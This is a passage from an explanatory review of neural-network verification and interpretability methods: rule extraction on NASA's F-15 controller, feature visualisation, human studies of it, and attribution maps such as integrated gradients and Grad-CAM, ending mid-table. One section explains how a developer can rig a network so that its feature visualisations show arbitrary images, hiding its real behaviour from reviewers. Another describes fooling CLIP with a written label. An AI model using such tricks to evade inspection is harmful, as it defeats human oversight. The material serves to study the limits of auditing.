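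The zeros in the last row more likely mean "no correction" than complete values of zero, because the network learns corrections. As complete values, they would mean that moving the stabilators does not pitch the aircraft, although these surfaces provide most of its pitch control. The pre-trained values may already have been right, or the identification program may not have been estimating those derivatives. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, describe a more worrying possibility. Once a learning controller works well, its commands hardly change, and the learning algorithm may start fitting sensor noise, which tends to drive the values it identifies towards zero.

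### How well the boxes describe the network

Darrah and colleagues measured fidelity only on the Iris data, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. They trained the network on four-fifths of the flowers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every flower had been in the test group. The rules and the network agreed on 82% of the flowers. They had no fidelity figure for the flight data, and wrote that they were still working out how to measure the rules' accuracy.

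Part of the difficulty is the shape of the cells, which in two dimensions are polygons, often with slanted sides. A rectangle drawn around a cell's data can extend into neighbouring cells, and it can miss parts of the cell where no training input fell. In the unrounded flight rules, cell 1 ends at Mach 0.7738 and cell 2 begins at 0.77404. At Mach 0.7739 none of the three rules applies, but the network still gives an answer.

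Such gaps can distort a comparison between the rules and the network. Elsarrar's (2019) dissertation, *Rule Extraction and Insertion to Improve the Performance*, which Darrah supervised, applied the same algorithm to forest fires in a Portuguese park. With 12 cells, the network predicted 73.5% of test cases correctly and the rules 75.8%. These percentages fit 50 correct out of 68 and 50 out of 66, so the rules probably scored higher only because two test cases fell outside every box and were not counted. With only the day of the week and rainfall as inputs, the network scored 81.5% and the rules 65.7%. Those figures fit 106 out of 130 and 44 out of 67, which would mean that about half the cases fell outside every box.

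Darrah's group developed a second algorithm that follows the cells' true boundaries and always agrees with the network. Elsarrar concedes that its rules are hard for people to understand, although a computer can run them in place of a fixed network.

Because the network keeps learning in flight, Darrah and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction to track changes, such as whether the network retains what it learned about normal flight after adapting to a failure. Starting the network in the same state each time would make it more predictable, but Jacklin and colleagues explain that this is impractical because the controller may have to restart in mid-air, after a computer reboot or when the pilot switches it on. On the F-15, a separate safety monitor could respond to changes that happened after any set of rules was written. It compared the networks' outputs with stored limits during flight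 and took the system out of its experimental mode if the errors were too large or lasted too long.

Taylor and Darrah argue in a later paper, *Rule extraction as a formal method for the verification and validation* (2005), that rule extraction counts as a formal method because it uses techniques from formal logic. That is a reasonable description of the notation, but the box rules summarise recorded inputs and prove nothing about other inputs. The team had earlier suggested checking the rules with a model checker, a program that tests every state of a system against a stated property. This has the same limit as the Pong proof, which covered the extracted tree but not the network.

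The 2004 paper describes faults that extracted rules could reveal, but does not report any found this way in the flown system. The F-15 did have a fault at the time, which was found by another method.

### The fault that the flights exposed

Mackall and colleagues describe four test beds, from the cheapest to the most realistic:

| Test bed | Fidelity | What is real |
|---|---|---|
| Batch simulation | Lowest | Nothing: models run on an ordinary workstation |
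| Simulator 1 | Medium | Some flight hardware |
| Simulator 2 | Higher | Flight hardware and the flight control computers, with their backups |
| Aircraft | Highest | The aircraft in flight, or its hardware connected to a simulation |

Testers do as much as possible on the cheapest test bed and move to a more expensive one only after testing thoroughly on the one before it. They make each of the pre-trained network's inputs fail, check that the computers keep up under the heaviest load, and have pilots fly the aircraft with and without failures. Under the sample specification, they also double and halve three important derivatives, including $C_{m\alpha}$, to confirm that the aircraft still flies acceptably.

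The pre-trained network first flew in 1999. Tech Briefs reported that the flights had achieved Level 1 handling, the best of three levels. But *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that pitch handling was worse than it should have been. The developers had trained the network on aerodynamic data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. They discovered the mistake only after the flights had finished.

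Comparing rules with the permitted input ranges would not have exposed this mistake, because those ranges were correct. A test against the training table would also have missed it, because the network could reproduce the table perfectly. A rule about $C_{m\alpha}$ might have helped, but only if a requirement gave the expected value for round nozzles or an engineer who knew that value read the rule.

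When the project restarted in 2001, the team left the error in the pre-trained network to see whether the learning system could detect it. In 2003 they flew an automatic 15-second manoeuvre at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, moving several control surfaces at different frequencies. The parameter-identification program estimated a correction to $C_{m\alpha}$ of 0.0025 on the first run and 0.0024 on the second, more than half the original value. Its estimates for vertical force were less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030 for one derivative.

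The dynamic cell structure network learned from these estimates, but the controller did not use its corrections. The aircraft recorded them and transmitted them to the ground. When Williams-Hayes added the corrections measured in flight to a simulation, the predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1. This passive trial met NASA's research objectives, but it did not show that the learning network could safely control the aircraft. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that a neural network did alter the F-15's handling in flight in 2006, during tests with deliberately introduced failures. By then NASA had moved to a different design, which adjusted the controller without first estimating the derivatives.

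### Credit decisions

A lender may have to explain why it refused a loan, but a neural network's score doesn't show the reason. In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) extracted rules from networks trained on three sets of real loan records. They tried three methods and found that two, TREPAN and the decompositional method Neurorule, gave compact rules about as accurate as standard statistical models.

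They then turned the rules into decision tables, which list every combination of conditions with its outcome. Suppose the conditions are whether an applicant has savings and whether they are already a customer. The table has four columns, and if the rules cover only three combinations, the fourth column has no outcome. If two rules conflict, a column has two outcomes. The F-15 rules would have been easier to check in this form, because the gaps between the boxes would have been visible.

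A credit manager at the lender could look up an applicant in the table of rules and give the reason for a refusal, or use the table instead of the network. The study's aim was to explain decisions, and it did not use the rules to find a fault in a network already in service.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the United States in the 1990s compared several models for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

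A separate program had learned rules directly from the same patient records. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment improved their chances. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

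Nobody had extracted the rule from the neural network, but the researchers decided not to use the network on patients because they thought it had probably learned the same pattern from the same records. They did not need to consider fidelity, since the rule was meant to describe the data rather than the network. They also did not need a written requirement to see the problem, because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

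Removing asthma from the network's inputs would not have been enough, because the network might have learned similar patterns that the rule program had missed. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable kind of model on pneumonia records. It too predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, as well as for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

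## Picturing weights, activations and preferred inputs

The doctors in the pneumonia project recognised that a rule was dangerous because it used words they knew. A network's hidden units aren't described in words, but a reviewer can still draw the weights that lead into a unit, the real inputs that activate it most, or an artificial input that a program has computed to activate it even more.

### Diagrams of small networks

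A Hinton diagram shows weights as a grid of squares, usually with a row for each unit and a column for each of its inputs. The size of a square shows the size of the weight, and its colour shows the sign. The four-input unit from earlier sections would appear as three large squares of nearly equal size and one tiny square in the other colour. An assessor could see that the unit treats *a*, *b* and *c* alike and almost ignores *d*. A column of tiny squares suggests that the network makes little use of an input, which is a problem if the network is required to use that input. However, the weights could also be small because the input's values are large, since a weight of 0.001 on an altitude of 30,000 feet still adds 30 to the sum.

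The grid gives little idea of how the units connect. In *Neural Network Visualization* (1990), Wejchert and Tesauro therefore proposed the bond diagram, which draws the network itself. Each unit is a circle whose area is proportional to its threshold. Triangles point from each unit towards the ones it connects to, and a longer triangle means a larger weight. Positive weights are red and negative ones are blue.

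A network with six yes/no inputs and two hidden units learned to recognise symmetrical patterns, such as 011110. A hidden unit can do this with weights of 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4, because the two inputs in each mirrored pair cancel when the pattern is symmetrical, and the sum is 0. Each pair needs a different size of weight. If the weights were 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, the pattern 100010 would also give 0, although it is not symmetrical. The bond diagram showed that the trained network's weights did differ between pairs, with the largest on the outer pair. If an assessor saw two pairs with weights of equal size, they would know to test asymmetrical patterns in which those pairs cancel each other.

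Watching the diagram change during training also helped explain failures. The signs of the weights settled early, and when one hidden unit started with the wrong signs, the training algorithm could not correct them later. The graphics exposed some errors in the program code too. On the team's basic workstation, the animation ran fast enough only for networks of up to about 30 weights.

Another kind of plot shows the boundary between the inputs that make a hidden unit fire and those that do not. With *c* and *d* off, the four-input unit fires when 2.1*a* + 2.0*b* exceeds 3.5. On a graph of *a* against *b*, the boundary is a straight line that cuts off the corner where both are 1. The reviewer can add the training examples to the graph to see which lie close to the line, where a small measurement error would change whether the unit fires. If all the examples lie on one side of the line, the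 unit responds the same way to every one of them. With more than three inputs, a reviewer can draw only slices, in which two inputs vary and the rest stay fixed.

A self-organising network is easier to map because each unit already has a position in the input space. For the second network on NASA's F-15, a reviewer could plot every unit on a graph of speed against altitude and draw the flight envelope as a rectangle. A unit left at zero speed and zero altitude would appear outside the rectangle, even if it matched no training data and so produced no rule. The graph would not show angle of attack, so the reviewer would need another plot to find units with impossible values for it.

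Taylor's book for NASA reviewers recommends pictures partly because the people who check a system may know little or nothing about neural networks. That makes sense for a network with six inputs, but not for GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier with 6.8 million parameters that many of the studies below use. At one pixel per weight, its Hinton diagram would cover about four-fifths of a 4K screen, and a newcomer would learn nothing from it.

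### Displaying activations

For larger networks, reviewers usually look at activations instead. They run images through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate one unit, and look at the top nine or so. In image networks, a "unit" usually means a channel, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Its activation is the average of the filter's outputs over those positions.

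If the nine images that most excite a unit all show dogs, the unit probably responds to something associated with dogs. It could be the eyes, the fur or the whole face, since these nearly always appear together. The top images also give little information about the many inputs that excite the unit moderately. Dao and Lee (2020), in *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, point out that there are too many pictures to inspect. GoogLeNet has about 7,000 units, so spending 30 seconds on each would take 58 hours.

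A projection shows a whole layer's activations in one plot. A layer with 512 units turns each image into a list of 512 activations, or a point in 512-dimensional space. The projection maps these points to two dimensions, with one dot for each image. Groups of dots may correspond to kinds of image, and a misclassified image may appear among the dots of another class.

Duch applied the idea to a network's outputs by giving each class one corner of a polygon. A simple version places each input at the average of the corners, weighted by the outputs. An input that the network confidently assigns to one class lands on that class's corner, and doubtful cases land further in. The plot helps a reviewer find problem cases, compare two networks, or see where a new input lies in relation to the training data.

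Flattening data onto a two-dimensional plot loses information. Suppose that four classes, A to D, occupy the corners of a square in that order. An input with outputs of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for C lands in the centre, and so does one with 0.5 for B and 0.5 for D. The outputs are split between different pairs of classes, but the plot shows both inputs as the same dot. Popular programs such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep near neighbours together but distort larger distances, so the gap between two groups may mean very little. Dao and Lee add that a plot may not explain why the groups formed. Plots can reveal suspicious clusters worth investigating, but a tidy plot is poor evidence that nothing is wrong with the network.

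### Computing a preferred input

Sorting a collection can find only images that are already in it. Activation maximisation computes a new one. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic version, which looks for the input with the highest activation. Researchers usually also subtract a penalty for unnatural images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$$

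Here *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation, *R*(*x*) is the penalty and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. The computation is like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on it and calculate *a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*).
3. Use backpropagation to find how a small change in each pixel would alter this value.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. With a step size of *η*, the update is

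$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$$

5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, or until the activation is high enough.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and a unit computes 2*x*₁ + *x*₂. Without a penalty, the program brightens both pixels until they reach their limit, so the picture is plain white. With the penalty $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, *λ* = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the pixels start at 0 and 0, move to 0.2 and 0.1, then to 0.36 and 0.18, and eventually settle at 1 and 0.5. This picture correctly shows that the first pixel counts twice as much. If we add $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ to the penalty to favour smooth images, the pixels settle at 0.83 and 0.67, and the picture becomes an almost even grey although the unit has not changed.

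Without a penalty, an image optimised to excite a unit tends to be a noisy pattern that means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add penalties that favour smooth or natural-looking images. Many also shift and rotate the image at random between optimisation steps, so that only patterns that still excite the unit after being moved remain. This makes the picture easier to read, but part of what it shows comes from the researchers' idea of a natural image.

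Sometimes nearly all of a computed picture comes from the built-in assumption about what images look like. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) computed pictures for a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many steps. One feature (a direction in the activations) was most active at three points in this process. At two of them, the pictures clearly showed a human figure, whatever the random seed. At the third, the activation reached only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at its strongest, and the result was a plain image much like what the assumption describes.

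The starting noise matters because the program climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. If a unit responds equally to a bright spot and a dark one, noise that happens to be slightly bright in the middle leads to a bright spot, and a reviewer who runs the program only once will miss the dark one. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) found this kind of variation in a model that predicts brain activity. The pictures for a brain area that responds to faces all looked like faces but differed between restarts. Even runs with the same seed diverged because of non-deterministic arithmetic on the graphics processor. The picture with the highest activation was not the clearest, so the paper recommends choosing examples by eye from several runs. That is reasonable for illustrating a known result, but a reviewer who keeps only the picture that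 looks right may throw away evidence of a fault.

### The neurons in CLIP

Feature pictures have led to an important discovery about CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues studied its units using these pictures and strongly exciting examples. They found units that respond to the same subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider".

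If a written word excites the same unit as the object it names, writing on an object might change how the model classifies it. The team tested this by sticking a label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed this fault, because photographs of mislabelled apples are rare. The researchers got the idea from the pictures, but they needed the test with a real apple to confirm the fault.

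### Whether the pictures help people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much such pictures help. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a GoogLeNet unit and nine from the opposite end of its range. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite the unit, so guessing would be right half the time.

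In the first laboratory experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with computed pictures and 92% with ordinary photographs, which the team had intended only as a baseline. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the figures were 72% for computed pictures and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Units known for their clear pictures were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, which does not support the common suspicion that published examples are unusually easy to interpret. Some participants found the computed pictures exhausting to interpret.

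One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as examples when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that the purpose is to explain how a network handles natural images. This answer works well if the network will receive only such images, but less well if a reviewer is looking for strange inputs that nobody has photographed.

Supporters of computed pictures also argue that these pictures isolate the cause of a response. Photographs cannot easily separate a dog's eye from its face, but a computed picture might contain only the eye. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 crowd workers. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph, with a plain square covering a different part of each, and had to say which copy would excite the unit more.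 Someone who knows the unit responds to eyes should choose the copy where the eyes are still visible.

| Experiment | No examples | Computed pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski, 10 people, 18 examples per trial | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Borowski, 23 people, 18 examples per trial | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Borowski, 23 people, one example per trial | Not tested | About 65% | 73% |
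| Zimmermann (2021), which covered copy? | 60% | 68% | 66–67% |

Computed pictures gave no significant advantage over photographs in the covering task, and both were only slightly better than no examples. Choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would be right about 63% of the time. Showing computed pictures and photographs together did not help either. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so lack of effort does not explain the result. The covering square had a fixed size and could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

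Larger networks have not made the task easier. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models with up to 89 million parameters. Photographs were more helpful than computed pictures for every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The team then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by asking participants to recognise a photograph from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the one that activated the unit most. With computed pictures, participants did little better than guessing. A picture of the input that activates a unit most is evidently a poor guide to how the unit responds to inputs that activate it slightly less.

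The scores may be too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the two-choice task but replaced the nine strongly exciting photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no useful information. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, apparently by using the weakly exciting examples to rule out the wrong answer. Subtracting these baselines reverses the order of the two models in the 2023 study. The advantage of photographs over computed pictures probably remains, because it also appeared in Borowski's one-example test, which included no weakly exciting examples.

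### Pictures that have nothing to do with normal behaviour

All these experiments assume that nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, show how a developer could make a unit's picture display anything at all. Suppose that unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to doughnuts. They add a small classifier, *E*, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an artificial one, and build a new unit:

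$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\left(F - k(1-E)\right)$$

The constant *k* is very large, say 100. If *D* is 3 and *F* is 5, a photograph (*E* = 1) gives 0 + 5, so *A* behaves exactly like the feather unit. An artificial image (*E* = 0) gives 3 + 0, so *A* behaves like the doughnut unit. Activation maximisation starts from noise, which *E* classifies as artificial, and its later images look artificial too. It therefore produces an image of a doughnut for a unit that responds to feathers in every photograph.

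Geirhos and colleagues applied this to the whole last layer of GoogLeNet, and also made units' computed pictures show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another of their methods, which needs no classifier, adds filters that are inactive on natural images and switch on only at the unusually high activations that computed pictures produce. With these filters, all 512 units in one layer of a different network had almost the same picture, and accuracy did not change.

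A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from a regulator, though Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether this will ever be realistic. Both methods add parts that the standard architecture lacks, so a reviewer who reads the code might notice the additions.

The more worrying result comes from an unaltered GoogLeNet. A good computed picture for the "cat" unit in the last layer should excite roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The computed pictures scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The computed picture does excite the cat unit, but it seems to do so through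 different earlier units than photographs of cats do.

They also prove that knowing which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activation guarantees almost nothing about its activation on other inputs. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, a reviewer can always guess 5 and be wrong by at most 5. For neural networks in general, no method that uses the two extreme inputs can guarantee a smaller error, because two units can share both extremes and respond in opposite ways to other inputs.

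The proof concerns the worst case among all possible networks, so it does not contradict the 82% that Borowski's participants achieved. Trained networks may well be more regular than the worst case, and the participants could draw on what they knew about dogs and feathers. Their scores show that pictures often contain useful information, but given the proof, a reviewer has no guarantee of this for the particular unit under review.

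Olah and colleagues, who developed the method that most of these studies tested, wrote in 2017 that feature pictures alone would not give a fully satisfactory understanding. They later recommended combining them with examples from the dataset. Geirhos and colleagues agree about combining methods, but warn that a developer can manipulate the choice of natural examples too. They consider feature pictures useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, advice that fits the CLIP case well.

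### Measuring whether a feature is understandable

Colin and colleagues also designed a replacement for the two-choice task. Participants saw a computed picture of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps of where it occurred in them. They then had to click where the feature would occur in a new photograph, or describe it in words. A click on an area of average activation scores 50, as expected from chance, and a click on the strongest point scores 100.

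The team analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about six image models. It used features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, had found in the activations, rather than single units. A conventional classifier trained on labelled images scored 86 on the clicking task. Four "foundation models" of the same size, trained for general use, scored between 71 and 80, with CLIP at 79.7. The scores measure the pictures, photographs and heat maps together, so they do not show how much the computed pictures contributed.

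Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score, so a reviewer's feeling of having understood a feature is unreliable evidence. Participants were best at locating features confined to a small part of the image. Interpretability had no significant correlation with the models' task performance, but with only six models, even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected.

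Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that using human participants to test every unit in GoogLeNet would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) therefore proposes scores that a computer can calculate from a unit's example images, and compares them with people's judgements. One score measures how clear the images' common theme is, and another measures whether they contain several unrelated themes. A reviewer could use these scores to decide which units to look at first.

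For a safety review, the most relevant test is whether pictures help people find and correct faults. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines two measures that distinguish this from understanding alone. Explanation utility is the share of a model's answers that people predict correctly with an explanation, minus the share they predict correctly without it. The same subtraction for the covering task gives 8 percentage points for computed pictures. Debugging utility is the corresponding difference in the share of errors that people fix. None of the experiments described here measured debugging utility.

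## Mapping which parts of an input drove the output

Feature pictures show what a unit responds to in general. Reviewers more often use an attribution map to find out why a network gave one particular answer. The map scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output and shows the scores as a heat map. Different definitions of "contributed" can give very different maps of the same photograph.

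### The plain gradient

The simplest map measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute it as follows:

1. Run the network on the image and take its score for one class, before the network turns its scores into probabilities.
2. Use backpropagation to find how much a tiny change in each pixel value would alter that score.
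3. Ignore the signs and, in a colour image, keep the largest of each pixel's three values.

In symbols, if $S_c$ is the score for class *c* and $I_{ijk}$ is the brightness of colour *k* in row *i* and column *j*, the map is

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|$$

The map takes a single backward pass to compute and is deterministic apart from rounding. However, it measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed. In the four-input unit from earlier sections, *a* has a weight of 2.1, so the gradient of the weighted sum with respect to *a* is 2.1 even when *a* is off and adds nothing.

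Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, saw the difference in a network that plays the video game Breakout. The gradient was strongest near the ball rather than on it, in places where moving the ball would have changed the network's ratings most.

The gradient can also miss an input that clearly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input:

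$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises steadily from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, then stays flat. Because the gradient at *x* = 2 is 0, a gradient map there would attribute none of the output to *x*, the only input, even though raising *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline, such as a black image, and the real input. Their method, integrated gradients, has four steps:

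1. Choose a baseline *x*′.
2. Create a series of inputs that change from the baseline to the real input in equal steps. With a black baseline, the photograph gradually fades in.
3. Calculate the gradient at each step.
4. For each pixel, average the gradients and multiply by the difference between the pixel's real value and its baseline value.

With infinitely many steps, the score for input *i* is

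$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

A computer has to use a limited number of steps. With five, it measures the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, gets an average of 0.4 and assigns only 0.8. With 25 steps, it assigns 0.96. The error is easy to notice because the scores should add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check this sum and add steps if it doesn't match. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps, but up to 1,000 for a translation network.

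Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justify integrated gradients with axioms because they could not find an experiment that reliably distinguishes a bad map from a bad network. If the map for a photograph of a cow highlights the grass, the map may be wrong, or the network may be relying on the grass. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that give the same output for every input to have the same map. Another, called "dummy" in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), requires a score of zero for any input feature that does not affect the output.

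The axioms don't settle every case. Suppose a network outputs the lower of two sensor readings, which are 1 and 3. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first sensor, because its reading is the lower one along the whole path from the baseline. Another method, Shapley–Shubik, switches the inputs from baseline to real value one at a time and averages each input's effect over the possible orders. It assigns half the credit to each sensor. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

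### How the baseline changes the map

For a network with one input, completeness requires the score to equal *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). In the example above, the score at *x* = 2 is therefore 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1 or more.

When a model has several inputs, the choice of baseline can shift credit from one input to another. For example, a detector for white lettering on a dark background might output the brightness of a letter pixel minus the brightness of a background pixel. If the letter is white (1) and the background is black (0), the output is 1.

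| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score for letter pixel | Score for background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey image | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White image | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three rows satisfy completeness. A reviewer would conclude that the network relies on the letter if they used the black baseline, and on the background if they used the white one.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that produces an output near zero, as all three images do, and contains no signal. They choose black for photographs. It is less clear what an absence of signal would look like in a chest X-ray, where air-filled lungs are dark. With any baseline, a pixel that already has its baseline value scores zero, so every black pixel scores zero when the baseline is black.

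Expected gradients, a later variant, averages the maps from many baselines drawn at random from a set of real images. This removes the arbitrary choice of one image, but the reviewer still has to choose the set and must also record the random seed.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, score positions in a late layer of an image network instead of pixels. Each channel in that layer responds to some visual pattern, and its activations still form a rough grid over the image. The method works as follows:

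1. Run the image through the network and record $A^k_{ij}$, the activation of channel *k* at each position.
2. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to each of these activations.
3. Average the gradients over all *Z* positions to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. At each position, multiply the activations by the weights, add them up and replace negative totals with 0:

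$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose one channel has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 3 at some position, and another has a weight of −0.25 and an activation of 2 there. The position's score is (0.5 × 3) + (−0.25 × 2) = 1.

The grid for VGG-16, a common image network, is only 14 by 14, so each cell covers about half a per cent of the image. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the map by one from guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass backwards through the network. They call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

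*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used occlusion, a more direct measurement in which the tester covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.25 for Grad-CAM maps and 0.26 for Guided Grad-CAM maps, compared with 0.17 for guided backpropagation. All three figures are low, since 1 would be perfect agreement.

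Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly, so that the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the two animals. They present this as robustness, but for a reviewer it means that a map can highlight the right object while the network gives an absurd answer. The relevant map for examining that answer would have been the one for "airliner".

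### The horse photographs

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Hans seemed to understand spoken questions. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that he was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them. Researchers now use "Clever Hans" for a model that gets right answers from the wrong cue.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, a linear model that works on statistics of small image patches. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

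The team made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector model's maps often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a line of text crediting the image's owner. Nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade of using the collection.

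The team then tested the suspicion by editing photographs:

- When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. The deep network's answer hardly changed.
- When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

The second edit is particularly convincing because the picture contained no horse. Sundararajan and colleagues had shown that LRP violates implementation invariance, but it still helped reveal a real fault. A method that fails an axiom can therefore still be useful, provided that the reviewer checks its results separately.

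The deep network also relied on a false cue. The developers had made photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs this padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only with SpRAy, a program that groups similar heat maps so that a person can look at one group at a time. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network was using the padding.

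SpRAy separated the Fisher vector model's maps for horses into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in upright photographs, and a tag in wide ones. A reviewer who had looked at only a few photographs from the first group would have found nothing wrong.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

In 2020 several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and examined what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

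The training data made it easy for the networks to predict the diagnosis from an image's source instead of from signs of disease. All 408 images of COVID-19 patients came from a collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and all 112,120 other images came from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks on X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

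Maps made with expected gradients suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the letters that technicians place on X-rays to mark the patient's left or right. The style of these letters differed between the two sources, and the shoulders were higher in the COVID-19 images.

To test whether the letters affected the network's output, the team swapped them between an image of a COVID-19 patient and an image of another patient. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison, since any cut-and-paste edit might change the output.

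| Edit | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
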